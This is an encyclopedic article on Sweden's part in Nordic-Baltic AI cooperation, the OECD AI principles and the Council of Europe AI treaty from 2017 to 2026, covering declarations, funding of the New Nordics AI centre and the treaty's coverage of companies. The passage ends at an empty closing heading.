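# Sweden in Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation and international AI governance, 2017 to 2026

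## The Nordic-Baltic declaration of 2018

Sweden has cooperated on artificial intelligence (AI) with its Nordic and Baltic neighbours since 14 May 2018, when the region's digital ministers signed a joint declaration in Stockholm. Swedish governments have since taken part in wider talks on AI governance in the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich market economies) and the Council of Europe (the human rights body in Strasbourg), and at a series of AI summits. Sweden's approach is often described as "innovation-first", meaning that it puts adoption and competitiveness ahead of new rules. The label is unofficial, and the 2018 declaration supports it only in part, because the ministers promised to avoid unnecessary regulation but also promised ethical guidelines.

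### A Nordic body with Baltic partners

The Nordic governments cooperate through the Nordic Council of Ministers. According to its own history, they set it up in 1971 and amended the 1962 Helsinki Treaty to make it their official intergovernmental body. It consists of about a dozen councils, most of which cover a single policy field. The presidency rotates, and Norway held it in 2017 and Sweden in 2018.

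Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are partners of the Nordic Council of Ministers, not members. The Council opened offices in their capitals in 1991, and a decade of aid followed. After the three states joined the EU in 2004, it made cooperation on equal terms its main priority there, though it was the Nordic ministers who adopted the guidelines for this cooperation in 2008. In digital policy, the Baltic governments have come closer to full membership. On 22 June 2017 the Nordic ministers for cooperation created a temporary council for digitalisation, and the Nordic Council of Ministers lists one minister from each Baltic state among that council's members.

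That council grew out of a meeting in Oslo two months earlier, the first to bring together all the Nordic and Baltic digital ministers. Jan Tore Sanner, the Norwegian minister who hosted it, had called the countries "European leaders in digitalisation" in the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *Invitation to Nordic-Baltic ministerial conference on digitalisation* (2017). The ministers repeated the claim in the title of their declaration, the Nordic Council of Ministers' *The Nordic-Baltic region: a digital frontrunner*. They based it on the digital maturity of their societies, the ambitions of their governments and the skills of their populations, but cited no figures. Chaffey (2017), a state secretary in Sanner's ministry, pointed on his blog to the countries' high places in international rankings and added that they would have to work hard to keep them. He also thought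 the text much more concrete than most that come out of international meetings, but warned that adopting resolutions was not enough.

### From Oslo to Stockholm

The 2017 declaration has three goals: digital public services that work across borders, more competitive companies, and a digital single market in the region. It does not mention AI. On 10 April 2018, 24 EU member states and Norway signed a declaration on AI, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. Peter Eriksson, Sweden's minister for housing and digital development, signed for Sweden. The signatories agreed to develop European industry and research in AI, to prepare for its effects on work and education, and to ensure "an adequate legal and ethical framework". In May the Swedish government published its own direction for AI policy in the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation's *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018).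 Its goal was to make Sweden a leader in using the opportunities of AI, to strengthen welfare and competitiveness. The government named four conditions for this: education and training, research, innovation and use, and framework and infrastructure. Under the last, it wrote that Sweden needed "rules, standards, norms and ethical principles".

### What the ministers signed

The Nordic Council of Ministers' Stockholm declaration, *AI in the Nordic-Baltic region*, is about a page long. The signatories were the ministers responsible for digital development in Denmark, Estonia, Finland, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden and Åland. Åland, a self-governing part of Finland, had not signed the 2017 text. Greenland has a seat in the digital council but signed neither text.

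After a preamble on benefits and risks, the ministers set themselves one overall objective, to develop and promote AI so that it serves people better, and seven areas in which to collaborate:

1. Better opportunities to learn, so that more authorities, companies and organisations can use AI.
2. Better access to data for AI, with better service to citizens and businesses as the purpose.
3. Ethical and transparent guidelines, standards, principles and values on when and how to use AI.
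4. Infrastructure, hardware, software and data that rest on standards, so that systems can work together and people can trust them.
5. A prominent place for AI in the European debate and in the Digital Single Market, the EU's programme for removing barriers to digital trade.
6. "Avoiding unnecessary regulation" in a field that is developing fast.
7. Use of the structure of the Nordic Council of Ministers to make all this easier.

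The seven areas mostly concern the use of AI. They do not include research, which has its own chapter in the Swedish national approach, and none of them includes a named project.

Parts of the wording appear to be Swedish in origin. In the preamble, the ministers wrote that countries which succeed in using AI while managing its risks responsibly will have an advantage in international competition, and linked this to a more efficient and relevant public sector. Nearly the same passage appears in the Swedish national approach and in *Sweden will create a leading international environment for collaboration on AI* (2018), a 16 May announcement by AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, about a new centre for AI collaboration in Gothenburg. A Swedish first draft is plausible because Sweden held the presidency and hosted the meeting, but civil servants could also have copied the passage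 from the declaration into the Swedish texts.

In a footnote, the ministers defined AI as both the intelligence that people attribute to a computer system and the research field that tries to build such systems. In practice, they wrote, it is a collection of digital tools with which machines can "perceive, learn and make decisions similar to human abilities". This definition is loose and a little circular. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a policy paper of 25 April 2018 that the ministers welcomed in their preamble, defines AI more tightly as systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. A law needs a definition that makes clear what it covers, but nothing in the Stockholm text depended on exactly what counted as AI, so the loose definition did no harm.

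The declaration's boldest claim is that widespread use of AI can double economic growth potential in the long term. A footnote cites page 16 of *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, a 2016 report by Purdy and Daugherty published by the consulting firm Accenture. The report compared growth in 12 developed economies in 2035 under two scenarios, one based on current assumptions and one in which each economy had fully absorbed AI.

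The result depends heavily on Purdy and Daugherty's decision to treat AI as a factor of production alongside labour and capital. Economists usually treat a new technology as something that makes labour and capital more productive. In Purdy and Daugherty's figures for the United States, AI as an ordinary technology adds about $0.9 trillion to output in 2035, and treating it as a new factor adds a further $7.4 trillion.

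Of the ten signatories, only Sweden and Finland were in the sample used by Accenture (2016), which named both among the countries whose growth rates could double. The ministers of Denmark, Norway, Iceland and the Baltic states signed a claim about growth although the model had no figures for their economies, and they presented a scenario as something that "can" happen. The Swedish government was more careful in its national approach, where it wrote only that some studies pointed to great potential for growth.

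### A declaration without a budget

The declaration is a statement of political intent, although the ministers used treaty-like language when they wrote that it would come into effect on the date of signature. The OECD's database of AI policies lists it as non-binding and still active (*Declaration on AI in the Nordic-baltic Region*, 2025). In its notice of the signing, *The Nordic and Baltic seek to maintain leadership in AI*, the Icelandic AI research institute IIIM called it a "letter of intent", which is about right. The ministers attached no money to the seven areas, set no deadline and gave nobody the task of reporting on progress.

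A non-binding text can contain more than this one does. The signatories of the EU declaration five weeks earlier committed to "a regular assessment of the achievements and progress made", and in Oslo in 2017 the ministers had asked the secretary general of the Nordic Council of Ministers to help draw up a follow-up plan. The digital council held the limited funds for digital cooperation. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *More efficient co-operation on digitalisation* lists one million Danish kroner in start-up funding for 2017, with a promise of sufficient resources for 2018 to 2020. That money was for the regional digital single market, so any AI project would have had to fit that purpose or find funding elsewhere.

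On 31 October 2018, Anne Berner, Finland's minister for Nordic cooperation, reported on digitalisation to the Nordic Council, the assembly of Nordic parliamentarians. She presented AI as one of three priorities, alongside electronic identification and 5G mobile networks. She said the prime ministers would receive an action plan for 5G that same day. She mentioned no plan for AI, but spoke of the region's interest in exchanging experience and working out how to solve the ethical and legal problems.

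### What "avoiding unnecessary regulation" meant

On its own, the sixth point commits the ministers to little, since any minister would oppose regulation he or she considered unnecessary, and they did not say which rules they had in mind. They may have meant that AI needed no laws of its own. They may have meant national rules that split the market, since in 2017 they had promised "flexible and adaptable regulations" and an end to unjustified demands that companies store data within a country's borders. Or they may have wanted to start with guidelines and standards and legislate only if those proved too weak.

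The best evidence comes from a Swedish memo written two weeks later, *Meddelande om artificiell intelligens för Europa* (2018), by Regeringskansliet, the Government Offices of Sweden. When the European Commission publishes a major proposal or policy paper, the Swedish government sends parliament a short memo summarising it and giving a preliminary Swedish position. This one, dated 30 May 2018, covers the Commission's AI paper. In it the government repeated the Stockholm clause almost word for word, but added a point the ministers had left out, that other ways of setting norms, such as standardisation, were worth considering. It also said it was important for ethical principles to guide the development and use of AI, and welcomed the Commission's emphasis on ethics. Its only criticism on risk was that the Commission had raised too few risks. It would have liked the paper to mention new kinds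 of cyberattack and the lower threshold for attacks on democratic society.

On this reading, the third, fourth and sixth points of the declaration together rely on guidelines and standards where other governments might legislate. This gives some support to the innovation-first description, but the Swedish position in 2018 can fairly be described as a presumption against early legislation, not as opposition to law as such. In the national approach, the government listed "rules" first among the things Sweden needed, and wrote that Sweden should push for international standards and regulations that both promote AI and prevent risks. In the Stockholm text, the ministers also supported the EU declaration, including its legal framework.

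The clause was also easy to support because it put no signatory at odds with the Commission, whose paper contained no legislative proposal, according to the memo. Sweden's later campaign against heavy rules targeted an actual law, the EU's AI Act of 2024.

### Sweden's promise to lead

The Government of Sweden's press release on the signing, *Sweden to lead AI cooperation in Nordic-Baltic region*, lists only four areas of work: skills, access to data, ethical guidelines, and standards. It omits the clause on regulation and the clauses on either side of it, about the European debate and the use of the Nordic Council of Ministers. Anyone who relied on the release would have thought the declaration was about skills, data and ethics. The four areas are the first four in the declaration, in their original order, so whoever wrote the release may simply have cut the list short. The omission is weak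 evidence of a wish to hide anything, because the government repeated the regulation clause to parliament within weeks.

In its release, the government also wrote that "Sweden will lead this cooperation", a statement that is not in the declaration. Eriksson said that the region already led Europe in digital development and that the declaration would expand cooperation between its countries. He said Sweden was now taking responsibility for leading that cooperation into its next stage "by moving the work forward and proposing necessary measures".

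The ministers did not name a lead country in the declaration, although in 2017 they had asked for a decentralised arrangement in which different countries would lead on different issues. Sweden was the obvious candidate in 2018 because it held the presidency. But its presidency would end at the close of the year, and Eriksson did not say which measures Sweden would propose, or when.

The next day, 15 May, the Nordic ministers for business and growth met in Stockholm and agreed to set up a working group on AI, according to *Nordiskt samarbete 2018* (2019), the Swedish government's annual report to parliament on Nordic cooperation. Their meeting was coordinated with that of the digital ministers. The report describes the working group as Nordic, without mentioning the Baltic states. A joint Nordic-Baltic centre for AI, New Nordics AI, did not open until October 2025.

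## From declaration to a Nordic-Baltic AI centre, 2018 to 2026

More than seven years passed between the Stockholm declaration and the opening of a joint AI centre. For most of that time, the Swedish government's promise to lead had few visible results. Nordic Innovation, an Oslo-based agency of the Nordic Council of Ministers that supports business, did the steadiest work. Sweden took the lead in 2024, but mainly through AI Sweden and less through its ministries.

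### Few results before 2024

There is no known list of the measures Eriksson promised in 2018, and no known action plan or progress report on the declaration's seven areas from the next five years. Minutes of the digital ministers' meetings may contain more, so their absence is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

The ministers published joint texts on other subjects through the Nordic Council of Ministers. The *Common statement on the importance of cooperation on digital security*, from about 2022, concerns the resilience of communication networks after the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. The ministers gave electronic identity more sustained attention. The *Declaration from the Nordic and Baltic ministers of digitalisation on cross-border identity* supports work to let residents use a national electronic ID in neighbouring countries, and the *Declaration from the Nordic and Baltic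 Ministers of Digitalisation*, from November 2025, covers the EU's digital identity wallets. National authorities were already responsible for these systems, which probably made follow-up easier than it was for AI.

Nordic Innovation's programme on AI and data ran from 2021 to 2024. Sunnanmark (2022), in *AI and Data programme*, a presentation for the agency, set out three work packages:

- **Nordic datasets:** find valuable public datasets and make them available across the Nordic countries.
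- **Capabilities:** find out what Nordic businesses need and which strengths they can build on.
- **Nordic Smart Government:** carry out an existing plan for the use of companies' economic data.

Four years later, Sunnanmark repeated the declaration's claim about growth, which was based on Accenture's scenario. By spring 2022 Nordic Innovation had held a hackathon online and at two technical universities, KTH in Stockholm and DTU in Denmark, and had commissioned the consultancy EY to map AI in the region. The national strengths in the presentation included private-sector innovation in Sweden, education and research in Finland, and a regulatory sandbox in Norway, where companies test products under a regulator's guidance.

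Companies across the region had trouble managing data, moving from trials to everyday use, and applying complicated rules such as the EU's data protection regulation. Sunnanmark noted that complexity favours large international companies. This supports helping small firms comply at least as much as it supports cutting rules. Eight of the recommendations in the presentation came from a 2020 study by the consultancy Rambøll and Research Institutes of Sweden, a state-owned research group. They were almost entirely about public data, for example common standards for publishing it and better access for companies. The study is one of the few identifiable Swedish contributions from these years, and it continued the declaration's second area.

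On 31 October 2023 the Nordic prime ministers, including Sweden's, met in Oslo and gave their ministers for Nordic cooperation three tasks concerning the risks of AI for democracy, according to *Nordic digital resilience* (2023) from the Icelandic Prime Minister's Office. The ministers were to track the use of AI to spread disinformation and explore a Nordic taskforce for this, seek access to platform data for researchers who study effects on democracy, and look for joint ways to resist threats from AI, including in small communities at special risk. The prime ministers were building on recommendations that a Nordic think tank on technology and democracy had presented in April.

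These proposals concern oversight and contain nothing about competitiveness, so they fit poorly with a purely innovation-first description. But their wording was cautious ("explore", "seek ways"), and the Baltic governments were not party to them. NordForsk, the Nordic research-funding body, repeated the three tasks in an early 2024 overview but reported no results. It is unclear whether the taskforce was ever set up.

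### How the centre came about

The idea for a centre came from a group of 23 experts whom Nordic Innovation brought together in 2023. They published five recommendations in 2024: a joint Nordic AI strategy, a centre for responsible AI, AI models and data in the Nordic languages, better skills, and more openness about the sustainability of AI. The centre was also meant to help carry out the other four, as Nordic Innovation's *Laying the foundation for a Nordic-Baltic AI Center* explains.

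On 30 August 2024, more than 100 people from government, business, universities and foundations met at the Danish parliament in Copenhagen for the Nordic-Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness. Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development listed a Swedish minister among the expected participants. The organisers, who included the Danish business groups DI Digital and Digital Dogme, published the forum's conclusions as *AI Vision for the Nordic region* (2024). The first of their three main proposals was the centre, followed by a hub for AI skills and a repeat of the forum.

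The organisers also wanted several regulatory sandboxes and common guidance on the EU's AI Act, because companies in some countries would otherwise get less practical help than competitors elsewhere. They feared that extensive regulation would add to an already heavy burden, and wanted the AI Act to "unleash rather than slow innovation". But they also asked the region to push for coherent AI rules worldwide, arguing that small exporting economies suffer when rules differ between markets. The organisers took sole responsibility for the text, so it is not evidence of the Swedish government's views.

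Nordic Innovation launched a preparatory project at the forum. It chose AI Sweden to lead, with the trade association IKT Norge and the business network AI Finland as partners. Nordic Innovation's *New Nordics AI* describes a plan for three to five years of funding, in which countries or companies would match the Nordic money. The partners were to base the centre on AI Sweden's strategy and ways of working.

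The emphasis shifted from responsibility to adoption as plans for the centre developed. The experts had proposed a centre for *responsible* AI, the Copenhagen organisers called it a centre for *applied* AI, and the preparatory project was for a centre for AI *adoption*. Part of this shift is only in wording, since the experts also wanted to help businesses adopt AI and the later texts still include commitments to responsible use. But adoption had become the main purpose by the time AI Sweden, whose mission is to speed up the use of AI, was planning the centre. This is better evidence for the innovation-first description than anything in the 2018 declaration.

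Sweden held the presidency of the Nordic Council of Ministers again in 2024. On 31 October, AI Sweden, five Nordic ministers and four other organisations published a joint article in national media on why the region needed the centre. On 8 November, the Nordic and Baltic digital ministers met in Stockholm, and AI was a main subject, according to Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development.

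In January 2025 the Nordic Council of Ministers announced plans to give five million Danish kroner (DKK) a year from 2025 to 2027, according to AI Sweden's *Nordic Council of Ministers gives green light to funding for Nordic AI* (2025). Jessica Rosencrantz, the Swedish minister responsible for Nordic issues, said she was proud that the region was stepping up its work on AI under Sweden's presidency. The project partners finished their report on budget, financing and governance in April, according to AI Sweden's *The foundation for a Nordic-Baltic AI Center has now been laid* (2025). In June the Council granted DKK 30 million, twice the sum it had planned. Neither AI Sweden's *The Nordic Council of Ministers grants Nordic AI center 30 million DKK* (2025) nor Nordic Innovation's *Nordic-Baltic AI Center becomes a reality* explains the increase, though the April report is an obvious possible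 reason.

### Who runs New Nordics AI, and who pays

New Nordics AI opened on 22 October 2025 with a ceremony in Helsinki, because Finland and Åland then held the presidency. Its main office is in Stockholm. The launch release, *Nordic-Baltic AI Center to catalyze rapid uptake of AI across the region* (New Nordics AI, 2025), names five founding organisations: AI Sweden, AI Finland, Digital Dogme, TEK Norge (IKT Norge in earlier documents) and Almannarómur, an Icelandic centre for language technology. None is a ministry, and several have close ties to industry. The centre is meant to help organisations adopt AI, start cross-border projects, develop policy proposals and give the region a stronger voice in the EU.

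Mikael Ljungblom, AI Sweden's head of policy, and Iida Lähdemäki of AI Finland became its interim directors. They were to set up the organisation, start the first projects and find more money, according to AI Sweden's *Mikael Ljungblom appointed interim Managing Director for New Nordics AI* (2025). By the time GRIP, a regulatory news service, published the interview *Turning Nordic-Baltic AI collaboration into action* in 2026, Gísli Ragnar Guðmundsson of Almannarómur had replaced Ljungblom. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, chaired the board. Sweden had the office but neither the chair nor a co-director. Both directors were still interim.

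Besides the Nordic Council of Ministers, the funders include Nordic Innovation, Google and Microsoft. In its launch release, New Nordics AI gave no amounts for the two companies. It also named no national government as a funder, mentioning only the "interest shown by national governments", although the preparatory project had hoped for national contributions.

The public grant is modest. DKK 30 million over three years is DKK 10 million a year, or DKK 2 million a year for each of the five Nordic countries. That is about €270,000 at the exchange rate used in AI Sweden's *Nordic-Baltic AI Center launched with base in Stockholm* (2025), perhaps enough for two or three experienced staff. If the three Baltic states are included, the annual amount falls to DKK 1.25 million per country. Nordic Innovation put the AI investment of a single Finnish trade association, Technology Industries of Finland,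 at €13.2 million, more than three times the whole grant.

### What it had produced by late 2026

At its launch, the centre announced three projects, on the AI Act, on language models, and on AI and energy. A year later, it had more plans and partners than finished products, at least publicly.

The AI Act Implementation Network has the clearest design. Nordic Innovation funds it for 2025 and 2026, and New Nordics AI leads it through Lindholmen Science Park, the Gothenburg company that hosts AI Sweden. Nordic Innovation's *Establishing a Nordic AI Act Implementation Network* describes a planned common platform that will collect compliance tools and good practice that already exist in individual countries. The main users would be small companies without their own lawyers. GRIP's *New Nordics AI brings innovation to the Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation* quotes Cecilia Leveaux, an adviser at the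 Nordic Council of Ministers, as saying that many small firms will never take part in a sandbox but still need help with the law.

In the later interview with GRIP, Lähdemäki said the centre aimed to build an "AI Support Hub" for companies and the public sector during 2026. She also said that a pre-study called the Nordic AI Union, on what a joint Nordic sandbox would require, was nearly finished and that New Nordics AI planned to build on it. Most companies she met wanted to know what the AI Act meant in practice. Guðmundsson saw a shortage of people able to audit AI models. Neither thought the EU's 2026 changes to the Act made the work less necessary, and Lähdemäki expected that uncertainty might increase demand for support.

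On 29 October 2025, within a week of the launch, the Nordic culture ministers met in Stockholm and agreed to provide separate funding for a network of national language model developers, which they asked New Nordics AI to run. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic ministers for culture invest in joint network for AI language models* (2025), the ministers were worried that companies disclose too little about their training data and that the models could marginalise smaller languages. The network is meant to share expertise and identify further needs, so a new Nordic language model would require another decision and probably much more money.

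The energy project is the hardest to trace. GRIP reported that the first industries the centre mapped would be data centres, energy and the data economy. In a later account of progress, the co-directors said they had mapped AI start-ups and funding opportunities, and that AI Sweden was mapping uses of AI in healthcare. They did not mention energy, and no published result from the energy project is known.

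Baltic organisations joined more than a year after the launch. At the opening, the Nordic Council of Ministers' *New centre for artificial intelligence launched to promote use of AI* (2025) described the Baltic countries as "due to be represented soon". Šimonytė (2026), in *Latvia joins Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation network*, reported that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania formally became partners at a forum in Copenhagen on 6 November 2026. Latvia's national AI centre had signed a three-year memorandum with New Nordics AI on 21 October, covering the AI Act, technology for regional languages, adoption by business, and digital skills. It is unclear whether the Baltic partners have the same say over budget and strategy as the five founders.

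Participants at the forum also received 14 recommendations, including wider use of tested AI in healthcare, AI in teacher training, and fewer obstacles for AI companies operating across borders. Several repeat aims from 2024 or 2018.

### Larger sums for research

Nordic cooperation on AI research has attracted far more public money than the centre. In February 2025, NordForsk opened a call for projects on responsible use of AI with a planned budget of 196 million Norwegian kroner (NOK), or about €16.9 million, plus €1.2 million from the Baltic countries, according to the Research Council of Finland's *NordForsk call* (2025). The funders, including the Swedish research council Forte, eventually awarded about NOK 300 million. In Forte's *NOK 300 million for research on AI* (2025), the council's Anna Herou gave the number and quality of applications as one reason for the increase.

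According to NordForsk's *New research projects to make the most of the potentials*, about 200 groups applied and 17 succeeded, with 163 researchers from 47 institutions in nine countries. The projects' subjects include AI governance, healthcare, workplaces and education, and each project has researchers from at least four Nordic or Baltic countries. The Swedish Research Council's *17 projects receive grants for research on responsible use of AI* (2025) counts 29 researchers from eight Swedish institutions, about 18 percent of the total. At the exchange rate in the call, the average project received about €1.5 million, slightly more than New Nordics AI receives from the Nordic Council of Ministers in a year.

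University researchers also formed their own partnership, Nordic AIR. The leaders of five national research centres, all Nordic, signed a memorandum creating it in Stockholm on 26 February 2025, according to HIIT's *National Academic AI Centers in the Nordics Formalize Collaboration* (2025). Sweden's member is WASP, a large research programme on AI and autonomous systems. The partners want to cooperate on basic research and advise politicians jointly. They mention no joint budget in their announcement.

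### Pooling resources and its limits

Leveaux told GRIP that no country or organisation could build enough capacity alone. Guðmundsson made the same point for Iceland, adding that if the Swedish tax authority develops an AI tool that works, the Icelandic one may be able to use it too. Sharing tools and producing common guidance on the AI Act are both cheap, the latter because much of the work of interpreting one law can serve several countries. DKK 10 million a year may fund quite a lot of this work.

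The argument is weaker for the centre's larger ambitions. The organisers of the Nordic-Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness wanted it to drive "large-scale investments in AI", and the preparatory project mentioned investment in language models and dedicated laboratories. The grant cannot pay for these. At best the centre can persuade governments and companies to fund them, and there is little sign so far that it has done so.

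Company funding is one way to fill the gap, but it creates a conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft sell AI and cloud services, and the centre promotes AI adoption, intends to develop policy proposals, and helps firms interpret the AI Act, which applies to both companies. Nothing suggests that either company has influenced the centre's advice, and Nordic Innovation, not the companies, pays for the AI Act project. Publishing the size and terms of the companies' contributions would make the risk easier to judge.

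The issue became more awkward on 6 November 2026, when the Nordic and Baltic digital ministers also met in Copenhagen. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that they adopted a statement saying the region relies too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services. At the same meeting, Norway announced that the safety of the most advanced AI models would be its top priority when it chairs the ministers' cooperation in 2027. It will follow up a call that Norway's prime minister and Finland's president made in September for human control of such models. New Nordics AI's three-year grant also ends in 2027, so the decision on further money may fall to governments whose digital agenda has moved some way from the adoption goals that AI Sweden helped build the centre around.

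## Sweden in the OECD and the Council of Europe treaty talks, 2019 to 2026

The Nordic-Baltic declarations contain no rules for AI. Sweden has worked on common rules in larger organisations, chiefly the OECD, which adopted non-binding principles in 2019, and the Council of Europe, which adopted a treaty in 2024. Sweden backed both texts, but there is very little public evidence of what it wanted them to contain.

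### Principles without legal force

The OECD AI Principles date from May 2019 and were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. They are a recommendation, which commits governments politically but not legally. Half of the text concerns AI systems and the people responsible for them, and covers benefit to people and the planet, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. The other half advises governments on matters such as research funding, access to data, skills and international cooperation.

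In May 2024 the OECD governments revised their AI principles, largely because of generative AI. Among other things, they added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm. They had already updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 to cover machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Council of Europe treaty adopts this definition almost word for word.

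Sweden has adhered to the OECD AI Principles since 2019. Every OECD member adheres to them, including governments with very different views on regulation, so Sweden's adherence is little evidence of its own stance. Sweden is not known to have contributed to the drafting.

Sweden was not a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), in which governments and experts work on responsible AI on the basis of the OECD Principles. GPAI (2021) lists 14 countries and the EU as its founders in 2020. Sweden most likely joined at the Paris summit on 11 November 2021. Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) reported that GPAI admitted Israel as its 20th member that day, along with four countries the article did not name, which would make 24 members. The OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)* later listed 25, with Sweden and Denmark the only Nordic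 or Baltic countries among them. Because the two totals differ, the date Sweden joined is not certain.

The best-documented contribution from Sweden came from Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University. She joined GPAI's working group on responsible AI in 2020, according to *Virginia Dignum joins the Global Partnership on AI* (Hansson, 2020). GPAI's experts serve as individuals, so she did not speak for the Swedish government. GPAI merged with the OECD's own work on AI in July 2024 and now has 46 member countries, including all the Nordic and Baltic states.

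### What the OECD found in Sweden

The OECD has also examined Sweden's own AI policy. In 2024 it used a survey and interviews to check how far each EU member had carried out the EU's coordinated plan for promoting AI. Its country note on Sweden, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the national approach of 2018 had no budget of its own. Independent agencies did most of the work, often without an explicit link to any strategy. The main one was Vinnova, the state innovation agency, which had run more than 800 AI projects since 2009 at a cost of about 2 billion Swedish kronor (SEK).

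The research programme WASP is much larger, with SEK 6.5 billion for 2015 to 2031, of which SEK 5.1 billion comes from a private foundation. The OECD counted research and data infrastructure among Sweden's main assets and described its AI education favourably. Healthcare was a weak point because regions and private providers keep separate records and have trouble sharing data.

By the OECD's account, Sweden spent generously on AI research and use but coordinated these efforts loosely. This account is poor evidence of Sweden's attitude to regulation, because the OECD was measuring progress against a plan to promote AI.

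*Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) replaced the 2018 approach. The government wrote that the OECD would include it in its follow-up of Sweden's wider digitalisation strategy. Two Swedish agencies, the Agency for Digital Government and the Post and Telecom Authority, are to monitor the AI strategy every year.

The evaluation had not taken place when an OECD analyst updated the OECD's database entry, *Sweden’s AI Strategy* (2026), on 26 November 2026. The entry lists the measures of success as adoption rates, research output, business innovation, computing capacity and efficiency in public services. The strategy also promises responsible and trustworthy AI, but none of these measures would show whether Sweden had achieved it. The measures fit the innovation-first description better than the strategy's stated aims do.

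### From feasibility study to treaty

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including all the Nordic and Baltic countries. In 2019 it set up a temporary committee, CAHAI, to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI published its feasibility study in December 2020. It finished its work on 3 December 2021 with a paper on what such a framework might contain, according to a Danish government memo on eu.dk, the Danish parliament's EU website.

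A new committee, the CAI, then began work on a treaty. On 30 June 2022 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers told the CAI to draft a binding framework convention, according to a Finnish government memo to parliament (Statsrådet, 2024). A framework convention sets general principles and leaves each party to decide how to carry them out. The CAI completed a second reading of the draft in December 2023 and approved the final text at its meeting of 11 to 14 March 2024.

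The member states' foreign ministers adopted the treaty in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024, as reported in Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. Parties must take measures on transparency, oversight, accountability, equality and privacy. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and make sure people have a remedy if a system violates their rights.

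### Sweden behind the Commission

Sweden is itself a member of the Council of Europe, but it did not negotiate alone. On 18 August 2022 the European Commission asked the EU's member governments for permission to negotiate on the Union's behalf, in its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). The governments agreed on 21 November. The EU was writing its AI Act at the time, and according to Statsrådet the Commission wanted a treaty that the Union could carry out through that law. Once the Commission had permission, Swedish officials had to make their case mainly inside the EU, in a working party that meets in private.

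There is no known government memo to the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, on the AI treaty, and no known statement of Sweden's position in the Riksdag's EU committee. Such a memo would normally help establish Sweden's position. The government sent one on the Commission's AI policy paper in 2018 and another, Justitiedepartementet's *Beslut om att underteckna och ingå FN:s konvention mot it-brottslighet* (2025), on a comparable case, the EU's plan to join a UN treaty on cybercrime.

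Finland's record includes details that are missing from Sweden's. The Finnish government informed its parliament about the treaty in October 2022, before the Commission had its mandate, and twice more in the summer of 2024. It said it had regarded the treaty as a mixed agreement, which the EU and its member states should join together. It had also asked the Commission and the Council's lawyers to analyse who had the power to sign. But it was prepared to let the EU join alone if most other members wanted that, partly so that the EU could sign on the day the treaty opened for signature.

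The clearest Swedish statement came after the talks had ended. Olle Thorell, a Social Democratic member of parliament, asked what the government would do to secure more effective regulation of AI that also protects human rights worldwide. Foreign minister Maria Malmer Stenergard replied on 30 October 2024 that Sweden had taken "an active role" in the negotiations, according to Utrikesdepartementet's *AI, annan ny teknik och de mänskliga rättigheterna* (2024). She gave no examples. She may have been referring to Sweden's presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2023, when it chaired most of the Council's working parties.

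On 28 August 2024, 24 EU governments voted for the decision to sign the treaty and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024), which does not name the three. Portugal and France added statements about the division of power between the Union and its members, but Sweden did not. In July 2025 all the governments, including Sweden's, voted to ask the European Parliament to approve ratification, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). Sweden clearly supported the treaty by then, but its vote on the finished text does not show what it had argued for during the drafting.

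### How far the treaty binds companies

The main dispute in the talks was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. According to a June 2023 forum post, *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, the United States, an observer, wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector, with each country free to extend it to companies. The EU opposed this. The post is a second-hand account, but the final wording looks like a compromise between those positions.

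Article 3(1) of the treaty, as published by the Council of Europe (2024), has two parts:

- **Article 3(1)(a)** covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. Each party must apply the whole treaty to them.
- **Article 3(1)(b)** covers all other private actors. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from their use of AI, in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose.

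For example, a company that runs an AI system to assess benefit claims on behalf of a municipality falls under (a). If the same company uses AI to screen its own job applicants, that use falls under (b).

Under (b), each government must declare how it will meet the obligation. It can apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not specify the minimum. A government could argue that its existing consumer and discrimination laws are enough, or perhaps even voluntary codes. It would have to report on its measures within two years of becoming a party, but the treaty provides no court or penalty if other parties find them too weak.

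PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, writes that the treaty exempts most private-sector activities, which will probably limit its effect. This criticism is right about governments that choose the second option, because their promise could mean almost anything, but "exempts" is a little strong, since governments still have to do something about the risks companies create.

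The argument for the compromise is that it made wide membership possible. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel all signed on the first day, and a treaty with strict duties for companies would probably have lost at least the United States. But the compromise also meant a weaker obligation in the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based.

The Finnish government made a different case for covering companies, telling parliament that clear rules would give them predictability and that uncertainty about requirements was bad for the market and for innovation. A government can therefore put innovation first and still want a treaty that binds the private sector. The Swedish government may have thought the same, or it may have preferred a narrower treaty. There is no known record of its view on Article 3, and Malmer Stenergard did not mention private companies in her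 answer to Thorell. The EU opposed leaving companies out, but that shows only that Sweden went along with the common position.

### The legal position in late 2026

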